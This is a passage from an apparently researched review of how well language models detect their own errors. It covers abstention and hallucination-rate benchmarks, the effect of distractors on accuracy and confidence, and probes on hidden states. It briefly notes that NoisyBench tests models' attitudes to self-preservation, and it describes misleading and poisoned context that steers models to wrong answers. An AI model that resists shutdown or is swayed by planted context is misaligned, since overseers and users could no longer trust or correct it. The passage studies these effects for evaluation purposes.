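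Keeping every answer may only reflect a response habit, so a second measure is useful. On one of the five tasks, models also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.913 for agreement between confidence and correctness and Haiku scored 0.834, the reverse of their order on selective withdrawal, where Haiku was far better. Gemini's score does not prove that it noticed its errors, because high accuracy alone can produce good agreement, as it did for Gemini 3 Flash in Park and colleagues' trivia study.

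Cacioli's sample items for these tasks also include no penalty for keeping a wrong answer, so a model that is 95% sure of each answer might reasonably keep them all.

The sixth task did set payoffs. A right answer earned full credit if the model answered directly and half credit if it took a hint, and declining earned a quarter. Answering directly was therefore the better choice whenever the chance of being right was above 50%. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 answered directly on 98.6% of items and Haiku on 84.7%. Sonnet scored 0.910 on the task, GPT-5.4 0.837 and Haiku 0.803, so answering almost everything directly was probably the right policy for Sonnet and GPT-5.4. That would explain their behavior more simply than Cacioli's conclusion that they monitor their answers without regulating what they do, whereas Haiku does both.

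### Larger models

Cacioli found three different trends with size on the task about claims and knowledge:

| Family | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (80B Instruct, 235B, Coder 480B) | 30.1 | 21.8 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.4 (nano, mini, full) | 17.1 | 22.4 | 27.7 |
| Gemma (1B, 12B, 27B) | 18.3 | 18.3 | 16.7 |

The figures are withdrawal gaps in percentage points. The task has only 90 items. For a model with ten errors, each error it withdraws changes the gap by ten points, about as much as the largest step in the table. Qwen Coder is also specialized for programming, so it differs from the other two models in training as well as size.

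Averaging over all five tasks changes two of the trends. Qwen's decline disappears, with gaps of 29.5, 23.1 and 31.2, while Gemma 27B falls to 10.9, well behind Gemma 12B at 21.0. Only the GPT-5.4 family keeps its direction, with the gap rising from 5.1 to 23.0 to 27.9. That family's accuracy rank also improved, from 18th to 14th to seventh, as one would expect if more capable models were better at detecting their errors.

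Liu and colleagues also report in their survey that studies generally find better metacognition in larger models, whether they measure discrimination, discrimination relative to task performance, or awareness of internal states. Games in which models choose between answering and delegating also suggest some improvement over successive releases. But Liu and colleagues caution that the evidence on size comes from few data points, mostly models with under 9 billion parameters or commercial models of undisclosed size. Better reasoning doesn't reliably improve metacognition. In one study they describe, reasoning models predicted their own success on tasks no better than other models did.

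When every model gets the same questions, a stronger model finds them easier, which raises its error-awareness score, but its remaining errors are harder to notice, which lowers it. Researchers could separate error awareness from capability by adjusting the difficulty until every model is right equally often, as Fleming and colleagues did with their patients. If stronger models still flagged more of their errors when every model was at, say, 65% accuracy, easier questions could not explain the difference.

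### A 47-point gap within one model

Ranking models by error awareness assumes that each model has a fairly stable level of it. In *The Metacognitive Probe*, Oliveira (2026) tested eight models and found that Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score on one test of confidence, 88 out of 100, and the worst on another, 41.

The test on which Flash did well had 24 questions with numerical answers, such as how many subway stations New York has. The model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and the score depended on the correlation, r, between confidence and correctness:

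score = 50 × (1 + r)

A correlation of zero gives a score of 50. The other test had 12 factual questions, with confidence rated from 0 to 100. Oliveira scored it by the squared difference between confidence and correctness, then deducted up to 20 points for varying confidence too little and up to 10 for using too narrow a range. Flash's reported confidence was 100 on eleven questions and 95 on the twelfth.

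Those deductions account for about 26 of the 47 points in the gap. The scorer marked eight of Flash's 12 answers right, which at almost full confidence gives a score of about 67 before any deduction. Oliveira set the cut-offs for the deductions after seeing the data, but the gap stayed between 30 and 56 points across nine plausible pairs.

One of Flash's four supposed errors was also a right answer. Its answer to a question about who won the 1998 Nobel Prize in Physics listed the three winners but included a middle initial missing from the answer key, so the automatic scorer rejected it. Counting that answer as right would raise the score before deductions to about 75, only 13 points below Flash's score on the other test.

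The high score is also uncertain. The rank correlation between Flash's confidence and its correctness on the 24 questions was 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.80. The results support only the narrower observation that Flash's confidence varied with its correctness on one set of questions and hardly varied on the other. The two sets differed in subject and in confidence scale, and either difference could explain this.

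### How often the newest models answer wrongly instead of declining

The most recent large comparison comes from Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests AI models. Its AA-Omniscience test has 3,000 factual questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software, and a model may decline to answer. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the "hallucination rate" is:

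hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + declined)

The company describes this as a tendency to guess, but the formula also counts wrong answers that a model gave with full confidence. A separate net score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave Google's Gemini 4 Carbon a hallucination rate of 11% and Gemini 4 Argon 4%, against 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and Argon 48%. Opus's net score of 48 implies an accuracy of about 65%. Claude Fable 5.1, then the most accurate model at 68%, had a net score of 46, which implies a hallucination rate of about 69%. For every 100 questions, these figures work out roughly as follows:

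| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Right, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 76% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 96% |

In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. It ranked Astra second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2, but did not give Astra's accuracy as a percentage.

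Among the four models in the table, the more accurate ones also gave more wrong answers. Both figures depend partly on how willing a model is to answer, so this pattern does not necessarily mean that accuracy conflicts with error awareness. A model that attempts questions when it is only 60% sure will get some extra answers right and others wrong. Argon might have been more accurate, and more often wrong, if it had declined fewer questions.

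The hallucination rate measures how willing a model is to abstain, but does not by itself measure how well it can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that answered 100 questions and got 60 right and 40 wrong would have a hallucination rate of 100%. If it instead declined half the questions at random, it would give about 30 right answers and 20 wrong ones. Its rate would fall to 29% (20 of the 70 questions it did not get right), even if it could not tell which of its answers were right. In an early September version of the results, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, as having the lowest rate, at 1%. A very small model can achieve that by declining almost every question it would get wrong, along with many it would get right.

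Accuracy and the hallucination rate are more informative together. Random abstention cannot plausibly explain Carbon's results, because 93% of the answers it gave were right and no model in the October results got more than 68% of all the questions right. If Carbon would get 70 of every 100 questions right when forced to answer them all, it declined about 12 of those 70 and 25 of the other 30. Leaving partly right answers aside, its withdrawal gap would be about 67 points. The gap for Opus could not be above 50 points, because it answered wrongly on half the questions it did not get right.

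Carbon's choices to answer or decline therefore probably separated right from wrong better than Opus's did. But Opus's underlying confidence might be just as informative, with a lower threshold for declining. To find out, researchers would need an answer and a confidence score from each model for every question, including the ones it declined.

The rate can change greatly between successive OpenAI models with little change in accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by only 4 points. On the revised questions introduced in October, the rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. A higher rate does not necessarily mean more wrong answers, because the rate is calculated only over questions the model did not answer correctly, which become fewer as accuracy rises. A model with 60% accuracy and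 a 50% rate gives 20 wrong answers per 100 questions, while one with 70% accuracy and a 59% rate gives about 18.

The rate also depends on the questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% for Argon on the older set, nearly four times its rate on the revised set, though its accuracy was similar (50% against 48%). To revise the set, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that were public or had become too easy, added new ones, and corrected ambiguous or faulty ones. Faulty questions could have inflated Argon's earlier rate in particular, because when a model gives few wrong answers, even a few right answers marked wrong can make up a large part of its apparent errors.

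Which of these models is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the benefit of a right one. Per 100 questions, Opus gives about 7 more right answers than Carbon and 13 more wrong ones, so Opus is the better choice only if the harm is less than about 0.6 times the benefit. Of the two Gemini models, Carbon gives 10 more right answers than Argon and two or three more wrong ones, so Argon is the better choice only if the harm is at least about four times the benefit.

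## What distractors do to answers and to confidence

Most of the tests described so far gave models only a question. In ordinary use, a prompt often also contains search results, earlier conversation or a user's mistaken suggestion, and any of these can turn a right answer into a wrong one. The harm depends heavily on the kind of material added.

### Kinds of distractor

Distractors can act in at least four ways:

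- Some trigger a habitual response that the model must suppress. In the Stroop task, psychologists print the word "red" in blue ink and ask for the ink colour, although reading the word comes more easily.
- Irrelevant text has nothing to do with the question, such as a random encyclopedia article in front of a mathematics problem.
- Look-alike text resembles the question or the passage that answers it. In a case from Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MisleadQA*, the question concerns California's minimum wage on January 1, 2015, and the misleading text concerns January 1, 2016.
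- Plausible wrong options give the model a specific wrong answer to choose. When Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, a model answered Geoffrey Hinton with 93% confidence. The winner was Michio Sugeno, so a multiple-choice version that listed Hinton would contain a strong distractor.

### Suppressing a habitual response

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adapted 13 psychological tasks to text and gave them to 54 open-weight models. In its Stroop task, each colour word came with a written colour label in place of coloured ink, and the model had to name the label and ignore the word. Accuracy was 92.6% when word and label matched and 55.5% when they conflicted. For people in the original study, it fell from 97.6% to 92.5%. The models answered with the word on 37.6% of conflicting trials, which accounts for about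 five-sixths of their errors on those trials, so most of these errors came from the distractor and not from general confusion.

The effect was smaller in large models. Among the nine with at least 27 billion parameters, conflict lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points, compared with 5 in people, and the uncertainty around that difference includes zero. The comparison with people is approximate because they saw real colours and had to respond quickly, while the models had no time limit.

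Good performance on matching trials proves little, because a model can name the label correctly by reading the word. The flanker task has the same weakness. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which the model must reply "A" if the middle letter of a string is X or C and "L" if it is B or V. In a matching string such as "XXCXX", every letter maps to "A". In a conflicting string such as "BBCBB", the middle letter maps to "A" and the others to "L". Six open models were nearly perfect on matching strings but got only about 40–60% of conflicting ones right, where guessing would give 50%. The models may have failed to suppress the response to the outer letters or failed to find the middle one, and de Langis and colleagues accept that their test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

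Conflicting strings affected a model's confidence as well as its errors. Even when the model answered a conflicting string correctly, it tended to assign the right answer a lower probability than it did on a matching string.

### Random text and look-alike text

The broadest comparison of text distractors comes from Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, which introduced a benchmark called NoisyBench. Its 11 datasets cover answering from retrieved documents, reasoning, social bias and attitudes to self-preservation, and using software tools. Each model answered every question under four conditions: with no distractor, with a random document, with a random chat history, and with look-alike text that a language model had written for that question. Lee and colleagues removed distractors that helped with the answer, which left 2,766 examples per condition. These are some of the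 average scores:

| Model | No distractor | Random document | Random chat | Look-alike text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on clean questions, but lower on questions with look-alike text. Gemini lost 38.3% of its score and gpt-oss lost 30.3%. Lee and colleagues conclude that strong performance on clean questions does not guarantee robustness.

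The comparison between Gemini and gpt-oss is weak evidence that accuracy and distractor resistance vary separately. With random documents and random chats, Gemini lost a smaller share of its score than gpt-oss did. With look-alike text, Gemini lost more, but the difference came from two datasets whose questions require combining several documents. Gemini fell from 84.0 to 33.0 on one and from 87.3 to 37.4 on the other, while gpt-oss fell from 77.0 to 72.4 and from 85.0 to 64.3. On the other nine datasets, both models had the same simple average loss, about 22%.

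The size of the losses also depends on how the scores are averaged. Lee and colleagues used the harmonic mean, which very low scores pull down sharply. The small DeepSeek model's loss of 80.6%, the largest in the study, is due in large part to one tool-use dataset where its score fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With a simple average, the losses would still be large, at about 45% for the small DeepSeek model, 29% for Gemini and 21% for gpt-oss.

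Irrelevant material did much less harm in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, a logic benchmark by Islam, Ameen and Hamid (November 2026). They gave 16 open-weight models a chain of four rules, such as "If X0 then X1", and asked whether the last item followed from the first. They then mixed in up to 128 rules about unrelated items. With 32 extra rules, 15 of the 16 models were still right at least 95% of the time, and nine stayed at that level up to 128. Each score came from only 20 trials, so a single error moved it by five percentage points.

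The two benchmarks differ in how strongly the distractors compete with the answer. The extra logic rules used random names that never appeared in the chain, so a model could discard those rules by matching names. NoisyBench's look-alike text was about the same subject as the question. The logic benchmark also has a flaw. The correct answer to every question with irrelevant rules was "True", so a model that always replied "True" would have scored 100% on those questions.

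In another part of the same study, one statement contradicted a step in the chain, and Islam and colleagues counted only "Indeterminate" as correct. The seven instruction-tuned models, which reply without reasoning at length, scored at or near zero. On both parts, they scored about as well as a model that always answered "True" would. The nine reasoning models scored between 7.5% and 72.5%, so some of them responded to the contradiction. The prompt never told the models to use "Indeterminate" for conflicting premises, so a model could have noticed the conflict and still scored low.

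Similarity mattered even more in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), where the task was to retrieve a numeric code from a long text. Accuracy was 100% when the other codes had a different label, such as "backup code", however many there were. It fell to between 0% and 7% with 20 to 100 distractors that repeated the target sentence and changed only the number. Nothing in the wording of these sentences shows which number is right, so the failures are weak evidence about how well models resist distractors. Some of the failed replies listed several candidate codes or added an unrequested statement of confidence, which was a sensible response to an ambiguous text. The study did not count how often this happened.

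### How a distractor leads to a wrong answer

Attention is the part of a language model that sets how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. Lee and colleagues measured it in Qwen3-4B-Thinking on simple arithmetic problems with an irrelevant sentence added. In a problem about a cat and a dog, for example, the added sentence gave a 46% probability that the animals had certain weights. The model placed far more attention on the added sentence when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly.

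This is a correlation, and a question that is hard for the model might cause both the stray attention and the wrong answer. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) traces the effect to particular attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention. These heads attended to the irrelevant text while the score of the correct answer fell. The pattern appeared whether the added sentence was about physics, another country or a different fact about the same country. The main experiments used the most damaging sentence for each question, which exaggerates the typical harm, but the pattern also held for randomly chosen sentences.

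Lee and colleagues sorted the pairs of question and distractor in NoisyBench by similarity and found that models reasoned longest and were least accurate on the most similar pairs. Longer distractors did not produce longer reasoning, so the extra reasoning was not just a result of having more text to read. Lee and colleagues think the models mistook similar text for useful information and kept examining it. They describe the result as a case where more computation makes answers worse. However, they measured the length of the reasoning and did not control it, so the similar distractors could have caused the long reasoning and the errors independently.

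Comparing related models gives better evidence about reasoning. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, tested models that answer questions about images. They added true but irrelevant details to 506 images without changing the right answer. The base model, Qwen2.5-VL, lost 6.3 percentage points of accuracy, while five reasoning models built from it lost 8.1 to 12.8. But blur and similar image damage affected the base model and its reasoning versions about equally.

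The ordinary and reasoning versions of Qwen3-VL are the most closely matched pair, answering 84.8% and 85.0% of the clean questions correctly. Distractors lowered the ordinary version's accuracy by 1.2 points and the reasoning version's by 4.0. The two versions therefore differed in distractor resistance despite having almost the same accuracy on clean questions, though the difference between the two drops amounts to only about 14 questions.

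Sun and colleagues also found that GPT-4o lost 7.5 points and GPT-5 only 3.6. Apart from GPT-5.5, which was included in a small medical study, GPT-5 is the newest frontier model in these distractor tests. None of the tests covers the leading models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Wang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to check their questions but tested only open-weight models. The size of these effects in current frontier models is therefore unknown.

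### Training models to ignore distractors

Lee and colleagues also trained three models on questions with distractors. Training on example answers usually lowered the scores. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, worked better. In one version, the reward depended only on the final answer, so a model received the same reward for a correct answer whether it had found the right passage, remembered the answer or guessed. In the other version, the model was also rewarded for copying or paraphrasing the helpful information in a marked part of its reasoning, which a second model compared with a reference passage.

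With look-alike text, the average scores were:

| Model | Before training | Reward for final answer | Reward for final answer and relevant material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 6.3 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 41.6 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

The additional reward added about two points for each model. The study's most striking improvement is probably miscalculated. The study reports that Qwen3-4B's average score with random documents rose from 35.7 before training to 55.5 with the additional reward, but the harmonic mean of the 11 published scores behind the 55.5 is about 45. That is still well above the 38.1 the model reached when only final answers were rewarded.

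The additional reward also made the models' reasoning follow distractors less often, which supports the claim that it improved their resistance to them. The scores alone do not establish this, because the table of training results has no condition without distractors, and a model that had only become more accurate in general would also score higher in every row.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a paper on the language model of that name, measured resistance more directly by comparing answers with and without irrelevant documents. The documents reduced the model's scores by 30–40%, but by only 10% after it was trained on example questions with irrelevant context. Training on examples can therefore work, although it produced poor results in NoisyBench.

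### Whether models notice that they have been misled

A misled model could still be useful if it were less confident in the answers that the distractor made wrong. Lee and colleagues tested part of this by adding between zero and ten look-alike distractors to each question and measuring the entropy of the model's output, which is how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy rose steadily with the number of distractors, so the models became less certain on average. They did not test whether entropy was higher on the wrong answers, so this result concerns the overall level of confidence and not discrimination between right and wrong answers.

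Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, tested discrimination using stated confidence. They gave two open models a passage that contained the answer, either alone or with two unhelpful passages, and asked for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. Passages that supported a wrong answer barely changed average confidence, and irrelevant passages raised it. Both kinds made confidence less informative about whether an answer was right, reducing AUROC2 by about 9% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 16% for a small DeepSeek reasoning model. Some of this reduction may only reflect that unhelpful passages make the questions harder.

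In a small medical study, *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) reached a similar conclusion about conflicting information, though the study's own figures qualify that conclusion. Nazzal wrote 45 descriptions of invented patients and asked GPT-4.1 nano whether each had Alzheimer-type decline or cognitive problems caused by depression. Some descriptions were clear, some contained conflicting signs and some left out important information. After controlling for the strength of the evidence, missing information lowered confidence by 4.8 points, while conflicting information had no detectable effect (p = 0.94).

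GPT-4.1 nano became less confident when the signs conflicted, but the drop was smaller than when information was missing. Its average confidence, calculated from Nazzal's table without adjusting for the strength of the evidence, was about 81% for clear descriptions, 77% for conflicting ones and 71% for incomplete ones. Adjusting for strength probably removes part of the effect of conflicting signs, because they also weaken the evidence.

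The model's confidence fell far less than its accuracy when moderate evidence for Alzheimer-type decline came with conflicting signs of depression. Accuracy fell from 100% to 44%, while confidence fell from 85% to 73%. In these cases, its confidence averaged 76% on right answers and 70% on wrong ones. The cases were three invented patients with three wordings each, and they accounted for five of the model's seven errors in the study. GPT-5.5 made no errors, so its AUROC2 is undefined.

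A model can also recognise misleading text and still follow it. Wang and colleagues selected questions that six open-weight models answered correctly without added text. Adding a false statement about the right place and date led the models to the wrong answer it supported in 75.4% of cases, and adding a true statement about a different place, date or entity did so in 29.3%. When asked in a separate task on 200 questions whether the true statement applied, the models correctly said it did not 62.4% of the time. On the questions they judged correctly, they still chose the wrong answer 20.3% of the time when the statement was in the prompt.

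This is a gap between monitoring the material and controlling the answer. The test's design may explain part of the gap, since the models gave the two responses in separate conversations and may not have checked the statement's relevance while answering. When Wang and colleagues told the models to use only applicable text and otherwise abstain, the models chose the misleading answer about half as often, mainly because they abstained much more. They also answered fewer questions correctly when the prompt contained the right information.

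### Answer options that improve calibration

Distractors seemed to help in Chhikara's 2025 study. GPT-4o got 35% of 4,326 factual questions right without options and 73% when given the correct answer alongside three wrong ones, and its calibration error fell from 0.450 to 0.037. The options helped as well as distracted, because the model could recognise a name that it would not have produced unaided, and random guessing would get a quarter of the questions right.

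Calibration probably improved more because accuracy rose than because the model judged its answers better. If GPT-4o was mostly overconfident, a calibration error of 0.450 at 35% accuracy implies an average confidence of about 80%. With answer options, accuracy rose to about the level of the model's confidence, which had changed little. Chhikara did not report AUROC2, so it is unclear whether confidence became better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

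Chhikara also concluded that larger models are more prone to distraction, but the options made GPT-4o lose a smaller share of its right answers than the much smaller Llama 3 8B. GPT-4o got 137 questions wrong out of about 1,520 it had otherwise answered correctly, or roughly 9%, compared with 62 out of about 207 for Llama, or 30%.

### Using distractors to find errors

Researchers can also add distractors on purpose, to find out which answers are fragile. Jawad and Caragea (2026), in *CaliDist*, first recorded a model's answer and confidence on a multiple-choice question. They then repeated the question with a distractor for each of the other options, such as "Wikipedia claims the answer is" followed by that option. From the new replies they calculated two quantities:

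instability = average over distractors of (1 if the answer changed, otherwise 0) × confidence in the new answer

confidence shift = |original confidence − average confidence with distractors|

Suppose a model is 95% confident in its first answer. With one distractor it keeps that answer with 90% confidence, and with another it switches to a different answer with 80% confidence. Its instability is (0 + 0.80) ÷ 2 = 0.40, and its confidence shift is |0.95 − 0.85| = 0.10.

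In the four models for which Jawad and Caragea compared accuracy with instability, accuracy was often above 80–90% when instability was at most 0.2, and it dropped sharply as instability rose. So a given model tends to be more accurate on the questions where it better resists distractors. A likely reason is that a model that knows little about a subject is both more often wrong and easier to sway.

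CaliDist uses this relation to correct the model's original confidence. It calculates a reliability score, (1 − instability) ÷ (confidence shift + a tiny constant), converts the score into a factor between 0 and 1, and multiplies the confidence by that factor. The conversion uses 200 questions with known answers. On Qwen3-8B, average AUROC2 across four datasets rose from 0.62 to 0.70. The changes caused by the distractors therefore contained information about the answer's correctness that the original confidence did not.

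The score can rate an answer as highly reliable when the model changes it under pressure but stays equally confident, which is the kind of failure the method is meant to catch. If the model in the example had been 95% confident both before and after switching answers, the confidence shift would be zero and the reliability score enormous. The method also helped little when it relied on stated confidence from commercial models. GPT-4o mini's average calibration error was 0.119 before correction and between 0.109 and 0.122 afterwards, depending on the type of distractor.

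Another method has the model write its own distractors. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, start from the observation that a model may accept almost any claim about an unfamiliar subject. Asked about a person called Kang Ji-hwan, it might give 60% confidence to a birth year of 1980 and, in a separate conversation, 60% to 1990. Both cannot be that likely. The method asks the model for alternative answers, obtains its confidence in each one separately, and divides:

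corrected confidence = confidence in the answer ÷ total confidence in all the candidate answers

With only these two candidates, the corrected confidence in 1980 is 0.6 ÷ 1.2 = 0.5, and each further year to which the model assigns some confidence lowers it. If the candidates' confidences total less than 1, the original confidence is unchanged. The method gives less weight to alternatives that duplicate one another or do not contradict the answer. It then averages the result with output consistency, the share of repeated attempts that give the same answer.

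In a preliminary test with Qwen3-8B on 1,000 trivia questions, the model's total confidence in ten candidate answers was higher on average when its own answer was wrong. It therefore accepted suggestions more readily on the questions where it was least reliable. On two sets of factual questions, the full method reduced calibration error by 0.077 and 0.092 on average compared with the best alternative. With ten requests to the model per question, it gave better results than consistency checking with 100.

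### Measuring all three abilities on the same questions

None of these studies tests whether task accuracy, distractor resistance and error awareness vary separately on the same questions. Hou and colleagues measured all three in the same 54 models, but with different tasks. On general-knowledge questions, the models' stated confidence had an average AUROC2 of 0.573, compared with 0.714 for people. Hou and colleagues did not ask the models how confident they were on the Stroop trials, so it remains unknown whether the models could detect errors caused by the word.

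Hou and colleagues found that AUROC2 rose with model size, by about 0.12 for each tenfold increase in parameters. But they found no reliable trend with size in how much conflict hurt performance in the Stroop task after they accounted for some models being related. The lack of a clear Stroop trend is not evidence that the two trends differ, though the two abilities might develop separately. Size was also closely related to the main pattern shared by the 13 task scores, so many of these abilities tended to improve together.

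In their NOVA experiments, Liu and colleagues recorded answers and confidence for the same questions with and without distractors. These experiments come closest to testing whether a model that resists distractors well also notices its errors well. But in their controlled comparison, which covered two models of about 8 billion parameters, they examined how distractors affect confidence and did not test that relationship.

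It is therefore unproven that a misled model is less aware of its errors than a model that makes equally many errors for other reasons. Look-alike distractors might produce mainly confident errors, like the trap items in Cacioli's battery, which most models got wrong while betting on every answer. Or they might just make questions harder. To find out, researchers could ask several models the same questions with and without distractors, record their confidence each time, and then choose easier questions for the distractor condition so that accuracy is equal in both.

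## Signals of error inside the model

When a model gives a wrong answer with high confidence, its output does not reveal whether anything inside the model distinguished that answer from a right one. Researchers who can read a model's internal activity can look for such a difference directly. Their results bear on three separate questions, which Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, sets apart:

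- What information about its errors does a model contain? This includes anything that someone examining its internal states could in principle recover.
- What information does its behaviour use? This includes only information that affects which answers the model gives, and which it keeps when challenged.
- What information can its self-report draw on? This includes only information that affects what the model says about whether its answers are right.

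If ChatGPT's internal states differed between *Varghese* and real court cases, the model contained a signal of its error. That signal would have affected its behaviour if it made ChatGPT less likely to cite *Varghese*, and its self-report if it changed the reply to "Is Varghese a real case". Most of the evidence from inside models concerns whether such signals exist, and some concerns whether they affect behaviour. Separate tests are needed to establish whether self-reports reflect the same signals.

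### How to train and test a probe

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a hidden state, a list of thousands of numbers that the next layer works from. A probe is a simple formula that takes one of these lists and estimates whether the answer is wrong:

probability of error = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state and w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The formula multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and uses the function σ to turn the total into a value between 0 and 1. Researchers find the weights as follows:

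1. They ask the model many questions and mark each answer right or wrong against a key.
2. For each answer, they record the hidden state at a chosen layer and token.
3. They adjust the weights until the formula gives high values for wrong answers and low values for right ones.
4. They repeat this for other layers and keep the one that does best on a separate set of questions.
5. They test the finished probe on questions that played no part in the earlier steps.

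Probes are usually scored with AUROC2, using the probe's output in place of the model's confidence. Probing does not change the model. A high score means that hidden states differ between right and wrong answers in a way that a simple formula can detect, but that difference could just reflect the topic of the question.

### Probes compared with asking the model

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to detect errors in four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. How well the probes worked depended heavily on which token they used. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the token "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right, but earlier studies had mostly probed the last token of the reply. On trivia questions, a probe on Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.71 at the last token and 0.85 at the answer itself. It scored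 0.76 at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. Much of the signal therefore concerned how likely the model was to get the question right.

Orgad and colleagues compared the probe with two methods that need no training. One asks the model whether its answer is true, and the other uses the lowest score that the model gave to any token of the answer:

| Method | Mistral, trivia | Mistral, mathematics | Llama 3, trivia | Llama 3, mathematics |
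|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Lowest token score | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Probe | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The probe did best everywhere, but the comparison favours it because it was trained on marked answers to the same kind of question and the other methods were not. Its lead over the token scores was also only 0.04 for Llama on trivia. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measured how much hidden states improve a detector that already uses the model's output. They raised AUROC2 by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model on multiple-choice questions, but by at most 0.004 on a task about whether identifiers existed in a database, where the output-based detector was already close to perfect.

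Probes also transferred poorly. When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one of ten datasets and tested it on another, it usually did better than chance but rarely better than the token scores alone. Probes transferred best between tasks that require similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of truth and no universal one. A probe trained on trivia therefore might not catch errors in legal advice.

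The signal also seems weakest for confident errors. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, sorted the questions by the pattern of answers, and trained probes to recognize each pattern from the hidden states of a single answer. For the Mistral model, the probe scored 0.84 at recognizing questions that produced many different answers, but only 0.67 at recognizing those where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. Users are also less likely to catch these consistent errors by asking again, because the model often repeats the same answer.

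The study's best-known result, that a model may encode the right answer and still give a wrong one, comes from the same 30 answers. Orgad and colleagues had the probe choose the answer it rated most likely to be correct. This raised accuracy on all three tasks they tried, and by 30 to 40 percentage points on some groups of questions, including those where the model was usually wrong but sometimes right. Those larger gains are partly due to how the groups were formed. If more than half of a model's answers to a question are the same wrong answer, a majority vote must fail, so any method that sometimes picks a rarer answer will look better. The overall improvement does not have this problem, so it is better evidence that hidden states can favour an answer the model seldom gives.

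### A model's own states and those of other models

A probe might predict a model's errors by recognizing hard questions, which requires no information specific to that model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They gave the models the same questions and recorded each model's hidden state at the end of the question. For each model, they trained one probe on its own states and others on the other models' states to predict whether that model would answer correctly. If a model has private information about its own errors, the probe trained on its own states should do better.

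Over all the questions, a probe on a model's own states had no consistent advantage over a probe on another model's states in predicting its errors. Probes on Gemma's states were often the best at predicting the other models' errors as well as Gemma's own. But Ashuach and colleagues noticed that the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, which could hide any private information. Suppose two models are right or wrong together on 80 of 100 questions, and a probe on the second model's states predicts that model's errors perfectly. The probe will also be right about the first model on those 80 questions, without any access to its states. This leaves little room for a probe on the first model's states to do better, even if they contain excellent private information.

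Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained the probes on all the questions but compared them only on those where one model was right and the other wrong. On the three factual datasets, the probe on a model's own states now did better than probes on other models' states, and this held for every model. The advantage was near zero in the early layers and grew from about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network, which fits the idea that the advantage reflects each model's success in retrieving a fact. There was no such advantage in mathematics, and on one of the two mathematical datasets the probes on other models' states usually did better. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of a mathematical problem lies in its structure, which any model can represent, whereas each model has its own gaps in factual knowledge.

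The factual advantage is small. Ashuach and colleagues found that the probe on a model's own states closed about 5% of the distance between the best rival probe and a perfect score. In a later run that included the larger Qwen-3-32B, the advantage for the three original models was between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUROC2, averaged over layers. Qwen-3-32B showed a similar advantage on two of the three factual datasets and none on the third. The published figures imply that on trivia questions where models disagreed, even the probes on a model's own states scored only about 0.5 to 0.6, little better than chance.

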